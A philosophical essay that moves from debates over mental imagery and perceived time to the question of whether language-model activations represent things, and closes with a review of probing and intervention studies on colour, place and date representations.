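The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought the times were evidence of what the students knew, but not of the form of their images. People know that it takes longer to look across a greater distance on a real map. Pylyshyn (2002) argues in *Mental imagery* that someone who has to imagine scanning a map simulates what it would be like to see this happen, including roughly how long it would take. Similarly, someone who imagines a performance of the *Minute Waltz* should take about a minute, but we can't infer anything from this about how the brain stores music.

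If response times depend on what people take the task to be, a different task should change them. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a map with a light at each location, wired so that whenever one light came on, another went off. The people then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. The distance between the lights made no difference to their response times. Distance also made no difference when people moved their attention from one place on an imagined map to another and then gave the compass direction from the second place back to the first.

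These experiments show that people can move from one part of a mental image to another without taking longer when the distance is greater. They are weaker evidence against inner pictures, because someone watching lights on a real map would also notice the next light without scanning the space between. They also do not prove that the students in the original experiment were simulating, although the instruction to imagine a flying speck makes this plausible.

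Pylyshyn objected more generally to the comparison with an array. A program can go from one point in an array to another without passing through the cells between them. A programmer could require it to pass through them, but she could equally require a program to work through a list of place names in order. Pylyshyn concluded that Kosslyn's theory explains the times only if the image lies on a real surface in the brain, where crossing a greater distance would naturally take longer.

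Imagery might also work like the place-cell models of route-planning, in which the brain represents a longer distance by a longer chain of connections, not by a longer distance in the tissue, without an added rule. This would fit the first half of the mediation argument as well as Pylyshyn's account does. Even a real surface in the brain would show only that vehicles of distance *can* have distances, which is compatible with the argument.

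### Imagery without an image

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that knowledge of this sort could not explain all the results, and that evidence about the brain was crucial. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) later found that the rates at which people scan mental images correlate highly with the rates at which they scan things they can see. This suggests that seeing and imagining share some mechanisms. Pylyshyn could answer that people know roughly how fast they look at things, and that two activities can share mechanisms without either involving a picture.

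Brain scans have greatly strengthened the case that seeing and imagining share brain machinery. Researchers can train a computer program, called a decoder, to tell from a person's brain activity what she is looking at. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* reports that decoders trained only on seeing can also identify what people are imagining. Some studies find the activity that makes this possible in early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and others find it in later areas. This may depend on the task, with early areas taking part only when people have to imagine fine detail.

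These results count against the hypothesis Pylyshyn defended, that imagining uses the same form of representation as any other thinking and differs only in its subject matter. He admitted that in his "heart of hearts" he didn't believe this hypothesis, but thought nobody had yet said how the form of representation differed. The results don't show that the brain contains pictures. A typical decoder treats a scan as a list of numbers, one for each small block of tissue. If someone shuffled the blocks in the same way in every scan, the decoder would work equally well, so its success doesn't depend on how the activity is laid out.

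Recent studies of people with little or no imagery raise a different problem for the picture theory. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, strong and weak imagers remembered pictures briefly during brain scans. The weak imagers included people with aphantasia, who report no visual imagery. The researchers could reconstruct the remembered pictures from early visual cortex equally well in both groups, and the information they recovered closely matched how precisely people remembered.

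*Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, by Cabbai and colleagues, reports a similar finding. People with aphantasia listened to evocative sounds, such as a cat meowing. Activity in their primary visual cortex carried information about what they heard, although they experienced no image. But when the same people deliberately tried to form images, this activity predicted what they were trying to imagine no better than chance.

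So the kind of activity that picture theorists took to be the mental image can occur when a person doesn't seem to see anything. This is evidence for the second half of the mediation argument, because it suggests that a person can remember a picture using a state of her visual cortex without being aware of an inner picture. It isn't proof, because researchers can recover information from a part of the brain that the person isn't using. To show that she uses this activity to remember, they would have to disturb it and find that her memory gets worse in the way they predicted.

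### A pattern on the visual cortex

Primary visual cortex is the best place to look for a vehicle that literally has a spatial layout. In *Deoxyglucose analysis of retinotopic organization in primate striate cortex*, Tootell, Silverman and colleagues (1982) injected monkeys with a radioactive sugar that builds up in active neurons, then showed them a flickering pattern of rings and spokes, like a dartboard. Afterwards they flattened the cortex, cut it into thin sheets and laid the sheets on film, where the rings and spokes appeared as dark lines.

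The copy was distorted. Each side of the brain receives only half of the view, and the centre of the view takes up far more cortex than the edges. On the flattened cortex, the half-rings became roughly parallel bands, with the spokes running across them. Away from the very centre, rings at 2, 4 and 8 degrees from the point where the animal is looking are roughly evenly spaced on the cortex, although in the view the second gap is twice the first. Neighbouring parts of the view still mostly go to neighbouring parts of the cortex, an arrangement called a retinotopic map.

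The existence of the map doesn't show that its layout represents anything. Suppose a surgeon could move all the neurons in this part of the cortex to new positions while keeping every connection and the time each signal takes. The rings and spokes would no longer be visible on the film, but every neuron would respond to the same light as before and have the same effects on the rest of the brain. The monkey would presumably see and act as it did before, since that would depend on which neurons are active and what they are connected to. The map could still be useful, because neurons that respond to neighbouring parts of the view exchange many signals, and keeping them close together saves wiring.

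Distances on the cortex also correspond poorly to the distances people see. A coin looked at directly activates much more of the map than the same coin seen out of the corner of the eye, but it doesn't look many times bigger. Pylyshyn adds that people see depth as well as height and width, but the map has only two dimensions.

In 1995 Kosslyn and his colleagues used brain scans to look for a link between the map and the size of mental images. Activity was greater towards the back of the visual cortex when people imagined something small, and greater further forward when they imagined something large. Seeing large and small things produces a similar difference. Pylyshyn objected that this shows a change in where the activity is, not in how much cortex it covers, so it can't explain why people find details faster in larger images. He allowed that the picture theory might have gained some support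 if larger images had produced larger areas of activity.

Scott Murray, Huseyin Boyaci and Daniel Kersten found something similar in 2006, in seeing rather than imagining. They showed people two balls in a picture of a corridor. Their images covered equal areas of the retina, but the ball that seemed further away looked bigger and activated a larger area of primary visual cortex. So the extent of the activity varied with how big the ball looked, not just with the size of its image in the eye.

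This is evidence that area corresponds to apparent size, but the area itself represents size only if the brain uses that correspondence, with later stages of vision responding to how widely the activity spreads. They might respond only to which neurons are active, and a larger area of activity always includes different neurons. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change the distances between the neurons without changing which ones are active or how they are connected, and then see whether the ball looked a different size. Nobody can do this yet. The map therefore gives no reason to doubt the first half of the mediation argument, even if the brain does use the map's layout to some extent.

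The map fits the second half well. Monkeys and people with normal sight have such maps without knowing it, and scientists had to discover them by experiment. Pylyshyn argues that even a person whose brain contained an inner display would see her surroundings and not the display. For example, the image on the retina is upside down, but the world doesn't look upside down.

### Seeing one thing before another

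The philosopher D. H. Mellor argued in 1981 that time is an exception. He agreed that perceptions of shape and colour need not have a shape or a colour, but thought that perceiving that one event comes before another requires perceptions in the same order. A person must see the first event, and her seeing it must affect how she sees the second. Since causes come before their effects, she must see the first event first. If Mellor is right, the first half of the mediation argument is false when F is the property of coming before something.

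Dennett and Kinsbourne rejected Mellor's claim in a 1992 article that emphasised an illusion called colour phi. Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau had published experiments on it in 1976. A red spot flashes, and about 200 milliseconds after it first appears, a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report a single spot that moves across and changes colour on the way. *Postdiction*, a review of such effects, notes that they tend to see the colour change abruptly at one point on the path rather than gradually. The brain has no information that a green spot is coming until it flashes, so it can produce the content *turned green halfway* only after that flash, although the content concerns a moment before it.

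Dennett and Kinsbourne distinguish the time that a state represents from the time when the state occurs. In January 1815, British and American troops fought at New Orleans because they had not yet heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty in Belgium fifteen days earlier. A commander in Calcutta might have heard about the battle several days before he heard about the treaty, but he would still have known from the dates on the letters that the treaty came first. The brain probably has nothing quite like a date on a letter, but it too could represent red as coming before green without representing red first.

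The story of the letters shows that this is possible for a person who reads reports, but colour phi doesn't show that experience works this way. Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two explanations of the illusion. In the first, the brain delays the whole experience until it has processed the green flash, adds the movement, and then produces the experience in the order red, moving, green. In the second, the person first experiences two separate flashes, and a false memory of movement replaces them almost at once. Mellor could accept either explanation. In the first, the parts of the experience come in the order the person reports.

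Dennett and Kinsbourne doubt the delay because they expect that people told to press a button when they see red would press it just as quickly when a green flash follows. They concede that a defender of the delay can say the button press began unconsciously. Nothing the person says or does would decide between the two explanations, so Dennett and Kinsbourne infer that there is no fact about which is right. In their view, the brain has no single place or moment at which contents become conscious. But two possibilities can differ even if nobody can tell them apart, and one can reject Mellor's claim without concluding that there is no fact about which explanation is right.

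She could instead suppose that a single state represents the whole movement at once. *Time Slices* proposes such a theory, on which conscious perception is a series of separate moments. The brain works out how long something lasted and encodes the duration as a kind of label, much as it encodes a colour. A conscious percept can then represent a movement from red to green without having an earlier part for red and a later part for green. On this view, there can be a definite fact about what the person experienced, even though the represented order of events is not an order of experiences.

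In a simpler example, some cells in a rabbit's retina respond when a spot moves in one direction and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way. To tell the directions apart, the circuit must be sensitive to which of two neighbouring points receives light first, so the timing of its signals matters. But once the cell fires, its activity can signal to the rest of the brain which way the spot moved. The start of the burst doesn't represent the start of the movement, and later stages of processing don't have to repeat the order in which the points were lit.

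Mellor could correctly reply that a retinal cell doesn't perceive anything, but his argument assumes that seeing one event precede another always consists of two perceptions, the first of which affects the second. A person who sees a spot dart from left to right may have only one perception, whose content includes the order. Mellor's description is more plausible for someone who sees lightning and hears thunder five seconds later.

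In *The color phi phenomenon*, Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021) object to Dennett's use of the illusion. They argue that if perception is physical, some brain activity must reflect what the person perceives, however the illusion comes about. They built a network of four simulated neurons in which two signals close together in time could produce outputs in the reverse order. A larger network with random connections produced an effect like colour phi, although they had not trained it to.

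Dennett and Kinsbourne can agree that some activity reflects the percept, since they deny only that everything has to come together in one place. The simulations show that an ordinary network could produce the illusion without a special mechanism that inserts the missing movement, but they don't show that order can be represented without ordered states. In the four-neuron network, a stimulus counts as perceived when its output passes a certain threshold, so the network represents the perceived order by the order of its outputs in time, even when it reverses the order of the incoming signals.

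## What could give an AI system's internal states their meaning

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. When such a network receives the word "coconut", each of its layers produces an activation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. As in the mediation argument, a representation need not have the properties of what it represents, so an activation could be about coconuts even though it isn't round, brown or hairy.

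But C isn't wet either, and nobody would take that as a sign that it represents rain. The critic of sense-data only had to show that a state could represent red without being red. Someone who claims that C represents coconuts has the burden of proof, and the fact that representation doesn't require likeness is no evidence for her claim.

Orlandi (2010), in *Are sensory properties represented in perceptual experience?*, holds that a state that carries information about something represents it only if two further conditions are met. The state must be able to occur when the thing is absent, which allows it to misrepresent, and it must be available for other tasks, such as forming beliefs or guiding movement. C seems to meet the second condition, since later layers use it to choose the next word, but we can't tell whether it ever misrepresents without knowing what it is supposed to match. C occurs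 in data centres where there are no coconuts, but if it is about the *word* "coconut", that is no more a mistake than printing the word in a dictionary.

### Meaning that readers lend

Ants crossing a beach might by chance leave tracks that spell "coconut". A passer-by could read the word, but its meaning would come entirely from her. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call this kind of meaning extrinsic, and call a state's meaning intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The word "intrinsic" is a little misleading, since they allow such a meaning to depend on the system's past and surroundings.

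The difference determines whether a reader can be mistaken. If the ants' tracks also happen to spell a word in another language, neither reading is the correct one. But if C has a meaning of its own, a researcher who labels it "coconut" may be mistaken, because it might stand for tropical fruit in general and the rest of the network might use it that way.

In 1990 Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem with a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every word she looks up leads her to more words she doesn't know. A language model's activations seem to be in the same position, since they are lists of numbers that lead only to other lists of numbers. We also can't always credit the meaning to a human author, as we can when a photocopier prints a page, because language models produce many sentences that nobody has written or thought before.

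Coelho Mollo and Millière are not asking whether language models understand anything. Some cells in the visual cortex represent edges, but nobody thinks the cells understand what an edge is. If C represents coconuts, it may also do so without understanding what a coconut is.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument that C could not be about coconuts comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it is good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer one of the castaways with the sort of reply the other would have sent. When it sends the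 signal for "coconut", it seems to mean nothing by it. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

Bender and Koller expected their octopus, which had learned only the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages, to fail if one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now handle such questions well, and Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways may never notice that the octopus is writing the replies. The prediction was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If the octopus could produce good replies from statistics alone, good replies don't show that anything in it is about coconuts.

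Bender and Koller took meaning to be a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, so their conclusion is about understanding a language. Williams points out that the story raises a similar doubt about internal states, because a text-bound model (one whose inputs and outputs are all text) seems to have nothing to represent except text. But most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it, so direct contact with a thing can't be a general requirement for representing it. Without that requirement, the story is a less persuasive reason to doubt that a model's states could be about coconuts.

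### What caused C

The immediate cause of C is the word in the prompt. If a state means whatever reliably causes it, C means the word "coconut". But the word also has a cause, because somebody wrote it, perhaps while looking at a coconut. Williams doubts that tracing the causes back this far helps much, since people constantly write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. If a coconut is in sight for only 20 of every 1,000 uses of the word, C is very weak evidence that one was there.

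C can carry another sort of information, though. In training, the network adjusted to many sentences about coconuts. People wrote that coconuts float and grow on palms because coconuts do float and grow on palms. If coconuts had been blue, people would have written different sentences, and C would probably have been different too. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly say that human writing carries the imprint of the world, and that a language model is another link in a chain of testimony, like the one through which most people know of uranium.

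Coconuts are among the causes of C, but so are the writers' beliefs, the light that reached their eyes and the conventions of English spelling. Landau and Keren apply a related difficulty, Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, to AI. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light can cause it too. On a purely causal theory, the state would mean *dog or horse in poor light*, and so could never be wrong. Similarly, tourists sometimes mistake other palm fruits for coconuts and write "coconut" about them. A purely causal theory gives no reason to say that C means *coconut* rather than *coconut or other palm fruit that a tourist takes for one*.

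### What training keeps

Theories of function are meant to solve this by picking out the effects that explain why a state exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts to survive. Training a network is similar, since it keeps changes that improve performance. C's meaning would then depend on which of its effects led training to keep it.

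Most language models go through two stages of training. In pre-training, a program gives the network a stretch of text with the next token (a word or part of a word) hidden, and adjusts the network to make the actual token more probable. C remains after this stage because it helps the network predict that "milk" or "oil" often follows "coconut". That suggests C has the function of tracking how people use the word.

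In the next stage, people compare the network's answers, and a program adjusts the network to make the kind they prefer more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who look only at factual accuracy. Suppose the network gives two answers when asked whether coconuts float, and the judges prefer the true one. If C helped to produce that answer, the adjustment favours C partly because coconuts do float. C can then acquire the function of carrying information about coconuts, and it misrepresents them if it leads the network to answer that they sink.

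On their account, C is about coconuts if it carries information about them, however indirectly, and training kept it for that reason. They call this referential grounding. People also use "grounding" for links between words and sensory representations, between words and other words, between two speakers' interpretations, or between words and a database. None of these links explains how a representation connects with the world, because each only connects it with another representation. Harnad's own solution has this gap because it tied symbols to sensory representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

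The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal adjustment could give a language model's states meaning, when the model is already impressive without the adjustment. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has nothing to do with whether its states have meaning, since some very simple animals have meaningful states. They are right, and a trait can also gain a function without changing much. For example, feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal fly.

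But on this account, C has this function only if accuracy about coconuts, or about something close enough to them, affected the second stage. If the judges saw hundreds of questions about aspirin and none about fruit, the network's activation for "aspirin" might be about aspirin while C was still only about word use. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept such a limit, restricting their claim to areas where the training emphasised accuracy. It is hard to say how wide these areas are, because the same numbers in a network contribute to answers on many subjects.

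They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that tracks the situation can predict many different sentences while storing less information than one that memorises them all. They find this most plausible in narrow domains such as records of board games, where the position on the board limits the next move. Text about coconuts is a less favourable case, because many people have repeated the unsupported claim that falling coconuts kill 150 people a year, and a network has to reproduce that claim to predict their writing well.

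### Which task does a text-bound model perform?

Williams reaches a similar conclusion from the theory that activations get their content from a structure they share with the world. C may be closer to the activation for "mango" than to the one for "income", much as coconuts are more like mangoes than like incomes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a correspondence gives activations content only if the system exploits it, so that the system's success at some task depends on how well the two structures match.
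2. What success depends on is settled partly by what counts as success.
3. An outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the system's behaviour in the past, as catching flies did for the frog's snapping.
4. Pre-training establishes a tendency to produce probable text. Training on human feedback establishes a tendency to produce answers that fit the facts.
5. So a text-bound model can have a task at which success depends on the world, and a correspondence with the world may help to explain that success.

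To show that the choice of task matters, Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard the news. A language model still completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model fails if its task is to name the capital, but it succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

By the same reasoning, the structure around C probably represents patterns of word use in a model that has only had pre-training, and may represent relations among fruits in one also trained for accuracy. But the task alone doesn't determine what the structure represents. A model that only predicts text might still use facts about the world to make its predictions. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capitals and introduce errors. And a model trained to be accurate might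 still rely on word statistics wherever these give the right answer.

Williams therefore proposes an experiment. A researcher changes the activations to match the world more closely, then changes them to match word statistics more closely, and compares how much each change helps. This works only where the world and word statistics differ. For example, people probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. For C, the researcher could use the coconut, which botanists class with peaches as a drupe but everyday writing tends to group with nuts. She would move C towards the activation for "peach", then towards the one for "hazelnut". She would count true answers if the model was trained for accuracy, but if it had only been pre-trained, she would have to measure how well it predicts text, even when the text is false.

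The fourth step of the argument is open to doubt because human judges can reward only what they believe to be true. If they believe the story about the 150 deaths, their feedback reinforces it. But it doesn't follow that the model's task is only to please the judges. A geography teacher also rewards the answers she believes, and her pupils still learn about rivers and not just about her opinions. When judges know the facts or look them up, the facts help to explain which answers they prefer, though when they share a mistake, the mistake explains their preference. Some training doesn't rely on judges' opinions at all, for instance when a computer checks whether a program the model has written runs correctly.

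### Words with a history

Words in a model's output might also mean something because they already mean something in English. Saul Kripke pointed out that many people know nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano except that he discovered certain axioms, which Richard Dedekind had discovered first. When these people say "Peano", they still refer to Peano, because they got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that this may apply to language models too. The text a model learns from is connected to the world by its history, and if the model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano, the name also refers to him when the model uses it.

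*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, for Kripke, a speaker borrows a word's reference only if she intends to use the word as others do. It isn't clear that a language model intends anything. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection and doubt that reference depends on communicative intentions. People rarely think consciously about following other speakers when they say "coconut", so how demanding the requirement is depends on what counts as an intention.

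Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument is about words, and C isn't a word. When someone says "coconut", their tongue movements help produce a word that refers to coconuts, but the movements aren't about coconuts. C might likewise help produce a word without being about what the word refers to. The theory implies that the model's output has a meaning that doesn't depend on who reads it, but leaves open what, if anything, C represents.

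### Cameras and robots

Many current models are no longer in the octopus's position, because they also take in pictures, and some control robots. A camera makes the causal chain from a coconut to C much shorter. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for grounding.

Their example of a model that handles pictures is CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. They doubt that its states are about the things in the pictures, because its training rewarded only correct matches. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about pre-training. People usually write "coconut" under a picture because it shows a coconut, so tracking coconuts would be an efficient way to match pictures with captions, just as tracking a board position is an efficient way to predict moves.

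Their robot example is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into simple steps, and a robot carries them out. Nobody retrains the language model on the results, so C doesn't change if the robot picks up a melon when someone asked for a coconut. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast such systems with newer ones, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and movements together. If training keeps C in such a system because it helps a robot grasp a coconut, C has a function that involves coconuts and depends much less on what people have written about them.

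They add that it can be unclear which part of a system has the content. A language model may work with an external memory, a search tool and a program that plans its next steps. A note in the memory about coconuts may get its content differently from C.

### A network that nobody trained

If a state's meaning depends on its history, two physically identical systems can differ in what their states mean. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical copy of a man. This "Swampman" walks and talks as the man would. But he didn't evolve and has never learned anything, so according to theories that base meaning on evolved or learned functions, none of his states represents anything yet.

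Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar network. Before training, the numbers in a network are random. Suppose that by chance they exactly match those of a trained language model. The network then produces C when it receives "coconut" and answers correctly that coconuts float. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that C would mean nothing in this network, because nothing in its past makes some of its answers successes and others failures.

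Many people will find this hard to believe, since the two networks would be equally useful to anyone with a question about coconuts. But functions in general depend on how a thing came about. Tissue that came together by chance in the shape of a heart might pump blood well, but if it stopped, it would not have failed to do what it was for. A critic can say instead that meaning depends on what a state does now. She then has to explain why some of its present effects count as successes, and if she appeals to what users want from the network, its meaning seems borrowed again.

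Nicholas Shea's theory, which Landau and Keren recommend for AI, makes the consequence easier to accept. Shea agrees that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they acquire it once he begins to learn from success and failure. On his view, a network can therefore acquire content through training, without evolution. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief further training would begin to ground the accidental network.

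They also consider a network that has had only pre-training but happens to end up with the same numbers as one also trained for accuracy. On their view, its states have only the content that pre-training can give them. If that is right, a researcher can't discover what C means by studying the finished network without knowing how it was trained. An ordinary copy of a model doesn't raise this problem, because its numbers come from the original's training.

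### Doubts about content of any kind

Some sceptics think that no training could give C a meaning. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) locates meaning in the public practices in which people use words and justify what they say. It draws on Robert Brandom, who holds that what an expression represents depends on what follows from it and what people commit themselves to by using it. On this view, an AI system might contain a detailed model of the world, but the model would be "a representation without a practice", because any model leaves things out and only people can determine which omissions are errors.

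People set the standards for success in training, but a shepherd also sets them for a sheepdog, and the dog's brain can represent sheep when nobody is interpreting it. The comparison is imperfect because the dog's brain already represented things before the shepherd began training it. Frogs take no part in any practice of justification, so anyone who thinks a frog's brain represents flies can't require such a practice for all content. A follower of Brandom could reply that the frog's state has content only in a weaker sense, but C might have content in that sense too.

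Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the 2026 blog post, objects that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as the one that keeps an oven at a set temperature. If tuning is enough for content, the controller's states represent temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this. The oven would have one very simple kind of content, but that wouldn't mean the oven understands heat.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes states that compress regularities in data, as activations do, from states that a system uses in ways that depend on what they are about. It isn't clear that language models have moved from the first kind to the second. Wu argues that the leading theories of representation can't explain this transition, because at some point each assumes a system that already represents. Dretske, for example, held that a state can gain the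 function of indicating something while an animal learns, but in Wu's view the animal must already have the right organisation to learn this.

This problem seems less serious for a network in training. Its numbers start out random, and training changes them by comparing outputs with targets, so no state of the network has to be about coconuts beforehand. The people who wrote the text could already represent coconuts, so the example doesn't explain how representation first arose. Unlike theories of function, Wu also requires that an error count as an error within the system's own organisation, and not just for an observer. Perhaps nothing in a frog registers a mistake when it snaps at a speck of dirt. C could then have content in the same sense as the frog's state without being the kind of representation that interests Wu.

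Even if C represents coconuts, it doesn't follow that the model thinks about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers Grindrod's proposal, based on Ruth Millikan's work, that language models produce meaningful words by using a mapping between their internal states and the world. Even if the proposal is correct, it doesn't show that the models use the mapping intentionally or have minds, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree.

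### Two uses of "representation"

Part of the disagreement is about the word "representation". Landau and Keren explain that in machine learning a representation is usually any internal encoding of data that a model can use, and engineers seldom need to say what fixes its content. Baker and colleagues describe an even broader definition, on which a state represents anything it carries information about. A person's heart rate then represents her excitement, and C represents coconuts, the word "coconut" and the fact that the prompt is in English. A narrower definition requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use, and the narrowest requires the system to actually use it. Baker and colleagues think each definition suits some kinds of research.

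In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that larger and better models increasingly represent the same inputs as similar because they are all approaching the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren object that this convergence doesn't settle what the activations are about. Two models might both place "coconut" near "mango" just because people use the words in similar ways. This explanation is less convincing when the similarities in an image model match those in a text model, though people also choose which things to photograph together.

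Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) avoids this mistake in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted translated activations from one language model into another, found a modest effect on the output in one of three model pairs, and described it as a transfer of the vehicle and not of meaning.

Even if C represents something in the philosophers' sense, it might not represent coconuts as people think of them. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because networks' training is so unlike a human life, they may track features of the world for which we have no concepts. C might represent something that coconuts share with sunscreen and rum, in which case "coconut" would be the wrong label.

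## Experiments on what language models represent

Suppose a researcher has given the label "coconut" to C, the activation that a language model produces for that word. C might instead represent something that coconuts share with sunscreen and rum. To find out, she can train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. She can also intervene by changing an activation while the network runs and seeing how the output changes.

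### Probes and interventions

To build a probe for latitude, the researcher feeds a model the names of several thousand cities and records the activation that each name produces at one layer. She then looks for a set of weights, one for each number in the activation. When she multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, the total should be close to the city's latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, chose the weights *W* that minimise

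‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

Each row of *A* is the activation for one place, and the same row of *Y* holds its true latitude and longitude. The first term measures the probe's errors. The second penalises large weights, so the probe is less likely to fit peculiarities of the places in the training set. The researcher then tests the probe on places outside that set. The usual score, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average.

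As with the decoders that read brain scans, a high score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the first number in a network's activation is the city's latitude, 60 for Oslo and 42 for Rome, and every later layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe would read the latitude perfectly, yet the network would behave the same without it. To test whether a network uses the number, a researcher could change Oslo's from 60 to 42 and ask the network whether Oslo is further north than Milan, which is at about 45. If the network relies on the number, its answer should now be no.

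This test predicts a particular wrong answer, which matters because almost any large change to an activation makes a network perform worse. A general decline is therefore weak evidence of what the activation was for. A failed intervention isn't conclusive either, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

The two rival explanations that Williams describes also apply to a match between activations and the world. The match may be accidental, or the model may be tracking patterns in text that happen to mirror the world.

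### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared colours with the representations of colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. For each colour word, they averaged each model's activations over 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red". For the colours, they used a survey in which 51 English speakers had each named 330 colour chips. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look.

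One test used the 18 most common colour words to check whether words for similar colours had similar activations. The score is 1 if colours and activations give the same ranking of similarity, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means the rankings matched on about 62 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant match remained, so the result is probably not due to chance.

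It is much harder to rule out that the match comes from how people use colour words in text. FastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, scored 0.23. Abdou and colleagues also found a worse match for colour words that often occur in fixed combinations with other words, as one would expect if the activations reflect how people use the words.

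Another test used a linear map to predict each chip's position in CIELAB from activations. ELECTRA scored 0.78 and BERT 0.76, while simple counts of which words occur together scored 0.70 to 0.72. The design may explain most of these scores. The researchers computed each chip's activation by averaging the activations of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people used each. If 40 people call a chip green and 11 call it blue, its average already reflects that it is a slightly bluish green. A linear map could probably use those proportions to place the chip fairly well even if each colour word had a random activation. The people who named the chips had seen them, so the averages contain information that came from their eyesight.

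A follow-up, *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023), found that the match weakens considerably for more abstract or subjective descriptions of colours. Neither result comes from an intervention. The colour studies therefore show that text preserves some similarities among colours and that models learn them, but give little reason to say that an activation represents red rather than the use of the word "red".

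### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark used much more data. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Llama-2, a family of models that Meta had already trained, and did the same with historical figures, works of art and news headlines. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe's *R*² on places not used to fit it was 0.91 worldwide but only 0.36 within New York City, where many of the places are obscure. For historical figures' years of death, it was 0.84. A more flexible probe did hardly any better, so a simple weighted sum is enough to extract the information.

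Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the probe might be learning where countries are from its own training data. If the model represented only which country a place is in, the probe could learn one position for each country and put every French town in the middle of France. It would score well even if the model didn't represent where France is. So they trained probes with a whole country left out and tested them on places there. Their measure of error was 0.07 when the country was in the training set and 0.16 when it was left out; random guesses would give 0.5. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own. The probes could still have relied on features for larger regions, such as continents.

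With this many places, coincidence is not a plausible explanation, but a probe that finds latitude may be finding something correlated with it, such as patterns in text. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that the locations of American cities can be roughly estimated from how often their names occur together in print. *Beyond Decodability* (Chrupała, 2026) deals with correlated features by reversing the direction of the probe, predicting the activations from several features at once to see what each contributes. Chrupała used this method on sound, grammar and vocabulary. For cities, a researcher could test whether true coordinates help predict the activations after accounting for which names occur together.

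*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data, with 17,381 American places and 29,503 songs, books and films, and fitted flexible curves and surfaces where the original probe had used straight lines. This describes in finer detail how Llama-2 arranges places and dates, but only an intervention can show that the model uses the arrangement.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported basic interventions on single neurons. Chen, Gan and colleagues went further in *More than Correlation* (2023), using two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When the input mentioned a city such as Tokyo, they moved the activation towards or away from the one their probe associated with the city's true coordinates. They then had the model complete a sentence saying which country the city is in. Moving the activation away made the answers much worse, and moving it closer made them slightly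 better.

So the models are sensitive to something along these directions. Williams objects that the researchers counted true answers, although the models had learned only to predict text, and that they didn't compare the effect with the effect of a change towards word statistics. Another weakness is that the larger effect was damage. Moving Tokyo's activation to Lima's coordinates and seeing whether the model answers "Peru" would be a better test.

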